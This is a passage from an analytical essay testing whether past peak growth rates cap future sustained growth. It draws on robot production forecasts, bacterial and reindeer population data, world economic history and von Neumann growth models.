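If these trends continued until 2031, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids that year and only 24 million quadrupeds, even though they now make five times as many quadrupeds as humanoids. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid projection much more speculative, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They trust the quadruped trend more, since companies buy those robots for inspection and security work.

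The table shows how sudden demand changed growth in earlier cases. Its last column divides the yearly growth factor after each shock by the factor before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
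| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude the two extremes, rubber and drones. Excluding rubber seems reasonable because that industry started from almost nothing, but excluding drones is harder to justify because they are the only kind of robot in the table.

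Multiplying a yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 adds 0.34 to 0.79 to the continuous growth rate. The method applies this increase in each of three years, which makes output 2.7 to 10.6 times what the old trend would have produced. The wartime surge came largely from unemployed workers, extra shifts and converted plants, so the estimate is sound only if the robot industry has similar reserves and doesn't exhaust them within three years.

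Industry probably has enough factory capacity and workers to sustain a surge in humanoid robot production for a time. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Even the higher figure is only 6 percent of the American aircraft industry's 1943 workforce. Carmakers could convert some existing plants in 6 to 10 months. Building a new factory takes as little as 6 to 9 months in China, though it usually takes longer.

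Their statement that the faster growth "can be sustained for years" is less well supported. Growth in aircraft output slowed every year after 1941, which an average over several years hides. Fighter output kept growing quickly for longer, but it grew by factors of 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6 in the four years to 1944, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*. These are all below the 2.8 in Denain and Rivière's table, which may cover different years. Using their average of 2.2 instead would reduce the speed-up for fighters from 2.2 to about 1.75, close to the figure for American tanks.

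That change makes a large difference by 2030. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that output every nine months. Three years of faster growth then bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year. With a maximum speed-up of 1.75, the top of that range would be about 17 million. Without any speed-up, production would still reach about 3 million a year under the assumed nine-month doubling, so the result also depends heavily on a trend that they call anomalous.

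Denain and Rivière partly correct for this by checking which parts and factories would run short. The tightest constraint is high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Allowing for the time needed to expand production, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million, and they think 100 to 200 million drones is achievable.

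These estimates handle one-time gains much better than the historical multiplier does, because they account for how much of each input is left to use. The multiplier would quickly fail if extended. Another three years at the same rates would take humanoid production to between 400 million and 6 billion a year by the end of 2033. Manufacturers would have converted the suitable car plants and added the extra shifts long before then. Further growth would have to come from new factories and robots that help build them, which Denain and Rivière leave out of their estimates.

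## Biological populations: maximum and realized growth

Robots that build more robots would be a self-reproducing population, and living things are the only such populations anyone has measured. Biologists know how fast many species multiply when nothing limits their growth. For a few of these species, they can also estimate how fast they multiply in nature.

### Logistic growth

The intrinsic rate of increase, r, is a population's growth rate when food, space and enemies do not limit it. *Effects of Body Size and Temperature on Population Growth* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004) pairs r with the carrying capacity, K, the population size at which births only replace deaths, so growth stops.

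The simplest way to connect the two is to assume that every additional organism lowers the growth rate by the same amount. The rate then falls in a straight line from r, when the population is tiny, to zero at K. If N is the current population,

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published this model, now known as logistic growth, in 1838. Solving it for a population that starts at N₀ gives an S-shaped curve:

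N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

A population at 1 percent of its carrying capacity grows at 99 percent of r. At 10 percent of capacity it still grows at 90 percent of r, although it has room for just over three more doublings. Near-maximum growth is therefore very weak evidence about how much room a population has left.

Bacteria that double every 20 minutes take 2.2 hours to grow from 1 percent of capacity to half, and another 2.2 hours to reach 99 percent. Their average growth rate over the whole climb is exactly half the maximum rate, r. After that they barely grow, so the sustained-to-peak ratio depends mostly on the length of the observation window. Over a window ten times as long as the climb, the ratio is 0.05.

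### How soon a 20-minute doubling uses everything up

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double every 20 minutes in warm, well-aerated broth, a rate of 72 doublings a day. One cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If its descendants kept up that pace, they would outweigh the Earth after about 132 doublings, or 44 hours.

A real culture stops growing much sooner. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which grows even faster than *E. coli*. Laboratories have grown it to a density of up to 60 grams of dry cells per litre, or roughly 200 trillion cells per litre. A single cell doubling every 20 minutes would produce that many in less than 16 hours. A tank a thousand times larger would allow only ten more doublings, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

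Oxygen usually limits growth before space does. According to Brückner and colleagues, a gram of *V. natriegens* takes up about 28 millimoles of oxygen an hour, more than twice as much as *E. coli*. At that rate, one litre of culture at the highest density would need about 54 grams of oxygen an hour. Water in contact with air holds less than 0.01 grams of oxygen per litre, which would last less than a second. Engineers can blow in air or pure oxygen, but large tanks often can't deliver it fast enough, so a culture can grow at top speed only while it is sparse.

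### Growth in the laboratory and in the wild

In 1962 the microbiologist Robert Eagon reported that *V. natriegens*, a bacterium from salt marsh mud in Georgia, could double in 9.8 minutes (Maida, Bosi and colleagues, 2013, *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Bacterium Vibrio natriegens Strain DSMZ 759*). The best figure since then is 9.4 minutes, a continuous growth rate of 4.43 per hour, or almost 39,000 per year.

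The record doubling time depends heavily on the food. In a simple medium with glucose as the only carbon source, the same species takes 21 to 25 minutes to double. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* reports that researchers have observed doubling times below ten minutes mainly in rich broths, and only for short periods.

Growth is much harder to measure in nature, because nobody can watch bacteria divide inside an intestine. Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, estimated it from mutation rates. In the laboratory, *E. coli* picks up about 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per site in its DNA each time it divides. In the wild, it picks up about 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ per site each year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives about 570 generations a year, or one every 15 hours. The researchers had the data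 to do this for five species.

| Species | Doubling time in the laboratory | Doubling time in the wild | Wild growth rate ÷ laboratory rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 20 minutes | 15 hours | 0.02 |
| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 hours | 0.02 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours | 0.21 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 30 minutes | 2.3 hours | 0.22 |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours | 0.60 |

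The last column is a kind of sustained-to-peak ratio, with the peak measured over hours and sustained growth over years. It varies thirtyfold between species. *V. cholerae* grows slowest of the five in the laboratory but fastest in the wild, while *E. coli* grows fastest in the laboratory and second slowest in the wild. These species give no support to the claim that a high peak predicts high sustained growth, though five are too few to settle the question.

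Habitat explains the differences better. *E. coli* spends most of its life in the gut, without oxygen and probably close to starvation. *Salmonella* can also survive for a year in soil, where it grows even more slowly. The *P. aeruginosa* in the study came from the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where food is plentiful.

These estimates are rough. The standard error for *E. coli* is almost 8 hours, and the method assumes that bacteria mutate as often per division in the wild as in the laboratory. Gibson and colleagues think stress probably makes wild bacteria mutate more, in which case they divide even less often than the table shows. Natural selection has the opposite effect because it removes harmful mutations before anyone can count them, which they estimate made the estimated doubling times about 37 percent too long. The figure for *P. aeruginosa* has some independent support.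 Another team estimated its doubling time in a patient's lungs from the amount of protein-making machinery in its cells and got 1.9 to 2.4 hours.

The gap between wild and laboratory growth is also smaller for a typical species than for *E. coli*. Across bacteria, the study estimates a median doubling time of about 7 hours in the wild and 3 hours in the laboratory. For some slow growers there is hardly any gap. *High-resolution metagenomic reconstruction of the freshwater spring bloom* finds that several lake bacteria with very small genomes double every 28 to 44 hours during a bloom, while their relatives in culture take about two days. Rich food doesn't seem to speed up organisms adapted to living on very little.

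The wild figures are averages, so growth can be much faster over short periods. *Vibrio* populations, for example, can lie nearly dormant for long periods and then multiply rapidly when food arrives. The figures also measure how often cells divide, not how fast the population grows. If every *E. coli* cell survived, 570 generations would multiply the population by a number with more than 170 digits. But nearly all of the new cells die or leave the body, and the number in a healthy gut stays roughly level from year to year, so the population's sustained growth rate is close to zero.

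### The reindeer of St. Matthew Island

Reindeer on St. Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, did not follow the logistic model, which assumes that a population's growth slows smoothly as it fills its habitat. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard brought 29 reindeer to the island as reserve food for the staff of a navigation station, who soon left. The island had no wolves, and people killed only about a hundred reindeer over the next two decades. The biologist David Klein counted the herd in 1957, 1963 and 1966.

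| Summer | Reindeer | Growth rate since the previous count, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 0.30 |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 0.25 |
| 1966 | 42 | −1.65 |

Nearly all the deaths probably came in the winter of 1963–64. Over the full 22 years the herd grew at an average of 0.017 per year, about 6 percent of its rate in the first 13. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, only one of the 42 survivors was male, and he was probably unable to reproduce. The last female died in 1981, as USGS's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer* records.

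Klein concluded that the herd was already short of food when a severe winter caused it to collapse. The animals had stripped the island of lichen, an important winter food, and weighed less in 1963 than in 1957. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), attribute the collapse to the weather alone. They argue that a herd short of food would have raised fewer young before it collapsed, but Klein's counts show about 60 calves for every 100 cows in both 1957 and 1963. His report showed a decline only because it used the wrong sample for 1957.

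They also doubt that crowding caused the growth rate to fall from 0.30 to 0.25. The founding herd had 24 females and only five males, so it could have grown by 83 percent in its first year and 68 percent in its second. Steady growth of 28 percent a year after that would match both later counts. In that case, the early rate was higher because the founding herd was mostly female, a one-time advantage much like the unemployed workers available to American factories in 1940.

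The evidence from the calves makes gradual starvation before 1963 unlikely. The case against weather as the cause of the crash is also weaker than it looks, because caribou herds on Arctic islands have crashed at very low densities. On Bathurst Island, 83 percent of the caribou disappeared in the winter of 1996–97, when there was only about one for every 33 square kilometres, compared with 18 reindeer per square kilometre on St. Matthew. But nobody measured the snow on St. Matthew in the winter of the crash, and Miller and colleagues have to rely on records from an island 400 kilometres away. More reindeer might also have survived if the lichen had still been there.

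Whichever explanation is correct, a forecaster watching the counts for a slowdown would not have foreseen the crash. The herd grew at close to its maximum rate for 19 years and then lost 99 percent of its members.

### Why small organisms multiply faster

Bacteria can double in minutes, while reindeer under excellent conditions take about two and a half years. Body size accounts for much of the difference. In 1974 Tom Fenchel compared published intrinsic growth rates (r) and found that they fall in proportion to body mass to the power of about −0.275. The same power fitted single-celled organisms, cold-blooded animals and warm-blooded animals, though growth rates at a given body mass differed between the groups. Hennemann (1983), in *Relationship among body mass, metabolic rate and the intrinsic rate*, found a power of −0.26 for 44 mammal species.

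Savage and colleagues explain the pattern by how fast organisms use energy. An animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as M^¾, where M is its mass, probably because the branching networks that carry blood and oxygen serve a large body less efficiently. The energy needed to build a new animal is proportional to M. The time to gather that energy is therefore proportional to M ÷ M^¾, or M^¼, and the growth rate is proportional to M^(−¼). If one organism has 10,000 times the mass of another, its population should grow at a tenth of the rate.

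Warmth also raises growth rates, because it speeds up the chemical reactions in cells. In their data, an organism at 30°C multiplies about 2.3 times as fast as one of the same size at 20°C. After allowing for temperature, they find that growth rate varies with body mass to the power −0.22, close to the predicted −0.25, across organisms whose masses differ by a factor of a trillion. However, the sample has only 30 species, from algae to rodents, and includes no bacteria.

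We can learn almost nothing useful about factories by extending the line from bacteria, because small differences in the power change the answer greatly. A factory weighing 100,000 tonnes has 10²³ times the mass of an *E. coli* cell. With a power of −0.25, a 20-minute doubling time for the cell becomes 21 years for the factory. With Savage's −0.22 it is about 4 years, and with Fenchel's −0.275 about 80, a twentyfold difference.

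There is also little reason to expect factories to fall on the same line. The law describes bodies that feed themselves through internal networks, whereas a factory can receive steel through several gates at once and get electricity from a power station it didn't have to build. A factory also doesn't make a complete copy of itself. Thousands of different plants make parts for one another, and the group as a whole reproduces. Still, the fastest doubling time in biology belongs to extremely small organisms, and a forecaster who applies it to large machines is ignoring a strong pattern in the data.

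*E. coli* needs about 40 minutes to copy its chromosome, yet its population can double in 20. *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg et al., 2024) explains that the bacterium begins the next copy before it has finished the last one. Chipmakers can overlap factory projects in the same way, so production can grow quickly even if each factory takes a long time to build.

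### From flies to machines

Forethought bases its estimate that robots could eventually double in days or weeks on the fastest-breeding animals with brains, because bacteria seem too simple to build a modern economy. A fruit fly kept at 29°C becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Forethought offers rats as a more cautious comparison because they are stronger and cleverer. Their population can double in about six weeks.

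The Earth could fill up before robots multiplied that fast, so Forethought checks whether there is enough room. The Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If 5 percent of it powered robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by early 2025, so the number could grow by a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. Forethought's middle estimate is that the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots has doubled three times, as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. If robots start out doubling once a year, their growth rate rises about a thousandfold over those 30 doublings.

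On these assumptions, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and all 30 about six years. The last three would take about two days in total. Growth over the six years would average five doublings a year, about 1 percent of the rate in those last two days. The early doublings, with technology close to today's, would take up most of the time. So even if robots could one day double as fast as flies, a planner could infer little from that about how long the whole expansion would take.

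Some readers think the comparison with flies is too cautious. One objected that biology should give a minimum for the speed of future machines, since there is no reason to think evolution has found the fastest possible design. The speed of a cheetah and the size of a blue whale don't limit what engineers can build. The objection seems logically sound. Evolution favours organisms that leave surviving descendants, and in most places that takes more than rapid breeding. For example, an *E. coli* that gave up its defences against starvation to divide faster would do well in a flask but badly in a gut.

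There is a little evidence that the fastest organisms are hard to improve. *Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes* reports that researchers disrupted genes throughout the genome of *V. natriegens* and found no mutants that grew faster. But switching off genes one at a time is a very limited kind of redesign. It could show that no single unnecessary gene slows the bacterium down, but it couldn't rule out a faster replicator of a different kind.

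The cheetah comparison also has a weakness. Engineers have already built cars and aircraft that are faster than any animal, but they have never built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

Another reader made the opposite objection, that organisms have advantages an industrial system would lack. Fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, so their doubling time leaves out most of the work of turning simple ingredients into living tissue. Plants and algae do start from simple ingredients, but they take carbon dioxide from the air and draw nutrients already dissolved in water. Industry has to dig up rock, crush it and break strong chemical bonds to get its metals, which can take ten or more times as much energy per kilogram.

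The same reader questioned a claim that duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in hours. Measured doubling times range from 1.34 to 4.54 days, with only a few records slightly below one day. Shulman's figure of a couple of days is consistent with these measurements. But duckweed is unusually well suited to fast growth, since it has no stem to hold up and nearly all of its cells either capture light or absorb nutrients. A machine that had to support its own weight or search for materials would have to spend energy on tasks that duckweed doesn't need to perform.

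That objection weakens the possibility claim for machines made of steel and silicon. It matters less for machines made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which could get their materials from air and water as plants do. Such machines would eventually reach limits too, because all the carbon in the air weighs less than the things people have already built.

Binder accepts that very fast reproduction is biologically possible, since the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours. But he points out that they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. He therefore estimates the limits of solar equipment from the energy needed to make it.

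One of Forethought's readers suggested a way around this problem. Engineers might breed a huge mass of small, fast-growing creatures, then turn it into large bodies, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, and these could build ordinary mines and power stations. If this worked, the rapid stage of growth wouldn't need to produce electricity or large structures. However, a caterpillar rearranges the tissue of one animal, and no known organism merges millions of separate animals into a larger one that can operate a mine. The power stations would also still have to be built from mined metal, which would limit how fast they could be built.

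## Economies: whether modern growth exceeded earlier peaks

Unlike a company, the world economy can't grow by drawing on something larger. It mines its own metal, builds its own power stations and trains its own workers. Estimates of its size cover thousands of years. If the cap claim were true, someone in 1700 who knew the fastest growth on record could have calculated an upper limit on growth over the next three centuries.

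### World output before and after 1700

Nobody measured world output in 1700, so economic historians estimate it by multiplying rough estimates of population and income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) combines the standard estimates into one series. The table shows some figures from this series in billions of 1990 dollars, with continuous growth rates calculated from them.

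| Period | Output at start | Output at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 78 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1100 | 120 | 164 | 0.31% |
| 1400–1500 | 190 | 274 | 0.37% |
| 1500–1600 | 274 | 350 | 0.24% |
| 1600–1700 | 350 | 397 | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 741 | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 1,128 | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 2,767 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 | 16,009 | 4.8% |
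| 1973–2019 | 16,009 | 73,640 | 3.3% |

Before 1700, world output grew fastest in the fifteenth century, at 0.37 percent a year. From 1700 to 2000, it grew 93-fold, an average of 1.5 percent a year. If the fifteenth-century rate had been a ceiling, output would have tripled at most.

Errors in the data are unlikely to explain why later growth exceeded the cap. Roodman takes his population figures for 1400 and 1500 from different sources, so part of the fifteenth-century jump may not be real, but removing it would only lower the record. He also reports error ranges for population from a historical database, which are 25 percent either way for 1700 and about a third for 1400 and 1500. If output was a third lower than estimated in 1400, nearly a third higher in 1500 and 25 percent higher in 1700, growth in the record century rises to about 1.0 percent a year, but growth over the three centuries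 after 1700 is still 1.4 percent. Only larger errors, all favouring the cap, would reverse the result.

Averages over a century hide brief recoveries from war or famine. If the record is the growth rate in the best single year, we can't tell whether later growth exceeded it, because yearly estimates of world output don't go back that far. A cap based on that rate would also be too loose to help. A limit of 5 percent a year, for example, would have allowed output to grow more than a millionfold by 2000.

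### How far each record was beaten

The growth rate broke its record many times after 1700, but usually by a modest factor. If growth was steady between the dates in Roodman's data, output took about 265 years to double from 1400, 128 years from 1700, 63 from 1820, 33 from 1870 and 14 from 1959. Output has not doubled that quickly since, and the doubling from 2000 took 19 years.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for more sudden jumps, in which world output doubled in some number of years, n, without first having doubled within 4n years. This test extends Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff to every time scale. The paper finds only two cases, and the industrial revolution isn't one of them. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000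 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

According to a note on the page, the spreadsheet behind this result was temporarily wrong in May 2020, but Roodman's figures give much the same result. The two exceptions are much less certain than the general pattern because the error range for population in 10,000 BC is 100 percent.

The finding suggests a looser limit, that output won't double in less than a quarter of the shortest doubling time so far. That limit has held for about 5,000 years. Today it would rule out a doubling in less than three and a half years unless a somewhat slower one set a new record first. But each new record lowers the limit. A forecaster in 1700 would have had to allow for a doubling in 66 years, then one in 17, then one in 4, all within three centuries.

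### Growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as long periods of steady growth with rapid transitions between them. Hanson's preferred model in the 2000 revision has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

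On this view, the claim that peak short-run growth caps sustained growth works well within a growth mode but fails badly when a new mode arrives. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson calculates that if another transition brings a similar increase, the economy will double about every two weeks, and that the change could come within a century. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, he puts the next doubling time at a month or less.

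Two increases in speed are very little to extrapolate from, and the number of increases depends on the model. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. This version splits the industrial era into a growth mode that doubles every 58 years and one that doubles every 15. The later increases are therefore smaller, and the next mode's doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years.

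The four-term version also did better when Hanson tested both on data that ended in 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. In his data, output actually grew 37-fold. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so this test doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it in 1700.

The preferred version has fit later growth poorly. It implies that growth in 2020 should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. Roodman's figures show 3.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. Part of the gap comes from the economist Brad De Long's output series, which Hanson used. De Long added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, which raises growth over that period by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

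The early data are weaker still. De Long estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he found in data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. Roodman doubts that this relationship applies to societies in which extra food mostly led to more people. His own series has a similar weakness. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population rises about 110-fold and income per person only 1.6-fold, and most of the income figures are interpolated. His estimates of early world output therefore mostly reflect population estimates, which historians have long copied from one another and adjusted.

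The hunting mode may not have existed as Hanson describes it. He relied on an estimate that half a million people were alive around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the arithmetic and found that the assumptions behind the estimate give 9.65 million. The researcher who had published the estimate acknowledged the error. The corrected number is more than twice the 4 million people estimated for 10,000 BC, which would leave no growth over most of the hunting era.

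Growth between transitions may not be exponential either. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. If these papers are right, percentage growth is fastest just after each increase and then declines. For example, productivity that starts at 50 and rises by 1 every year grows by 2 percent at first, but by only 1 percent fifty years later.

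### Extrapolating the acceleration

Some researchers have tried to predict new records by assuming that growth will keep speeding up. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of accelerating growth to population estimates covering nearly 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026 (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

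Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the world's population was then doubling about every 30 years, and that the formula projected it would double every five years by 2016. The forecast for total population stayed roughly accurate until the 1990s, about two decades after population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970. Growth later fell to about 1 percent as people had fewer children.

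Roodman built a more careful model of output that includes random shocks. In his preferred estimate, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46 percent faster. The reasoning is that a larger economy produces more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. In this model, an expanding economy's growth rate keeps exceeding its earlier peaks, and output most likely reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen. He takes the prediction as a sign that the model omits something important, such as natural resources, and that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

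A forecaster using his model in 1700 would not have expected the growth that followed. He refitted the model at each date using only earlier data and found that growth was unusually high compared with its predictions in the first century of the industrial revolution and unusually low since 1960. Without the random shocks, his formula implies growth of about 7 percent a year for an economy as large as the world's in 2019, more than twice the actual rate.

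### Fast-growing places before industrialization

A forecaster in 1700 could have looked at the fastest-growing places, such as the English colonies in North America, instead of the world total. Benjamin Franklin argued in 1751 that colonists married twice as often as Europeans and had eight children per marriage instead of four. He reasoned that if half the children grew up and people married at about twenty, the population would double every twenty years. In the same passage, quoted in American Heritage's *Brave New Crowded World*, he estimated that there were over a million English colonists, although scarcely eighty thousand had crossed the ocean.

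The English economist Thomas Malthus used a doubling time of 25 years, or 2.8 percent a year, in his 1798 essay on population. He thought this growth was "probably without parallel in history" (quoted in *Population in History*), but he also called it "short of the utmost power of population". He was therefore claiming that such growth was possible, not that it was the maximum. *The Demographic History of Colonial New England* puts the growth of both Canada and the white population of the English colonies at about 2.5 percent a year in the eighteenth century. Europe's population rarely grew by more than 1 percent a year for long. Colonial growth was even faster in the seventeenth century, but immigration accounted for more of it.

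Earlier growth in the colonies was a much better guide to how fast populations would later grow than earlier growth in the world total. Before 1700, world population had never grown by more than about 0.24 percent a year over a century. It then grew three times as fast for three centuries, but even when its growth rate peaked around 1970, it was still below the colonial rate. Human biology helps explain why. The colonists married young and had very large families, which left limited room for any population to grow much faster through births alone.

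Output has no such biological limit. If income per colonist was roughly constant, colonial output also grew at about 2.5 percent a year. World output grew at 3.8 percent a year from 1950 to 2019, about one and a half times the colonial rate and ten times the world record from before 1700. The colonial rate was therefore a better predictor of modern world growth than the earlier world record, but it was not an upper limit.

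The colonial rate may have come close partly by luck. Settlers expanded by taking and farming Indigenous people's land, which the whole world couldn't do, while modern growth has depended heavily on new technology. French incomes would have been a poor guide to modern growth. In Roodman's data, income per person in France rose by 26 percent between 1300 and 1400, or 0.23 percent a year, in the century when the Black Death left fewer people to share the land. It then stagnated until 1700. Over the next three centuries, world income per person grew three times as fast as France's had in that best century.

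Hanson suggests that science gave an earlier sign of modern growth. From around 1750, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years. World output took about a century to double at that time, but it eventually reached a similar pace. He considers this only weak evidence. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so the match depends on what one counts. Someone in 1750 would also have needed a reason to watch journals instead of the many other things that were growing quickly.

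### Countries that caught up

Data since 1950 cover enough countries to test the predictor claim. In *Growth Accelerations*, Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005) searched more than a hundred countries for times when growth in income per person rose by at least 2 percentage points. Growth then had to average at least 3.5 percent a year for eight years, and income had to end above its earlier peak, which excludes simple recoveries.

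They found 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in a given decade, and the median increase in growth was 4 percentage points. The count depends heavily on how long the growth has to last. With a five-year window they found 125 accelerations, and with a ten-year window only 37.

Many of these accelerations lasted. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of them for another ten years. Income kept growing by more than 2 percent a year in 37 cases, grew more slowly in 16, and fell in 16. Accelerations that followed economic reform were more likely to last than those set off by external shocks, but most reforms produced no acceleration.

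Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. Across samples of 66 to 142 countries, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36, so past growth explained only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in later growth. A country that grew 5 points faster than average in one decade could be expected to grow 1 to 2 points faster than average in the next. Growth in the 1970s was not correlated with growth in the 2000s. The predictor claim is therefore true for countries, but weak. It is stronger for booms, where about 44 percent of above-average growth carried over to the following decade, compared with only about 7 percent of below-average growth.

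They also list 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, only one year more than the minimum their method allows. Seven episodes were still under way when the data ended. All but two of the other 21 ended in slower growth, and the median rate afterwards was 2.1 percent, close to the world average.

China was the biggest exception, with 33 years of growth above 6 percent by 2010. Pritchett and Summers still expected it to slow down. Income per person had grown by 9.7 percent a year in the 2000s, and one of their regressions predicted 5.0 percent a year from 2013 to 2023. According to official figures, the actual rate was between 5 and 6 percent, much closer to the prediction than to the earlier rate.

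China's boom also contradicts the cap claim for the fastest-growing part of the world economy. Chinese income per person grew by about 8 percent a year from 1977 to 2010, far above the colonial rate of 2.5 percent and the 1.7 percent that the United States has averaged since 1820. Later output growth thus exceeded both the world's record and the record of its fastest self-sustaining part, so both forms of the claim fail for output, although later population growth did not exceed the colonial record.

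China grew so fast partly by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so it would need another source of equally rapid improvement. This weakens Davidson's argument that 30 percent growth is only three times what large economies have already achieved.

US output grew 19 percent in 1942, and no large economy has sustained growth near that rate. Treating it as a cap would rule out 30 percent growth, but the only historical support for the cap is that nobody has exceeded it yet. In 1700, the same was true of 0.37 percent growth for the world economy.

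## Calculating a growth ceiling from how fast machines can make machines

The growth records of whole economies come from times when workers were scarce and people consumed most of what they produced. They can't show how fast output could grow if machines did all the work and most of their output went into building more machines. A forecaster can instead calculate that rate from data on the inputs needed to make each product, including the machines.

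### Two goods that make each other

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method in 1937. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explain his general version, in which any number of processes turn some goods into others. Two goods are enough to show the idea.

Suppose an economy has only machines and power stations, and neither wears out. Making one machine a year takes the work of half a machine and the output of a quarter of a power station. Building one power station a year takes the work of two machines and hardly any power. If the economy has 400 machines and 100 power stations, 200 of the machines can use all the power to make 400 new machines a year. The other 200 can build 100 new power stations a year. Both stocks grow at a continuous rate of 1 per year, so they double about every eight months.

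No other way of using the equipment can sustain faster growth. If a power station is valued at two machines, making one machine a year ties up equipment worth one machine, and building one power station a year ties up equipment worth two. In both cases, equipment produces at most its own value in new equipment each year, so the total value can't grow faster than 1 per year. This limit is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest balanced growth an economy can sustain with given production methods if it reinvests all output.

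One good can grow faster for a while if the economy starts with an unbalanced mix. With 100 machines and 100 power stations, there is spare power. If every machine makes machines, their number grows at 2 per year and doubles in about four months. The 200 machines then use all the power, so some of them have to build power stations. Throughout the burst, the combined value of machines and power stations grows more slowly than 1 per year, because much of the power goes unused.

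### From nine industries to 398

Economists can use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to apply the method to a real country. Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966), in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, did this for the United States in 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947, merging the industries into nine groups. They found that output could grow by a factor of 1.92 to 2.39 a year. They considered these rates "unreasonably high", because the tables left out workers and the stock of equipment that each industry needs. They also warned that the method finds the fastest-growing self-sufficient part of an economy, which might produce only rabbits.

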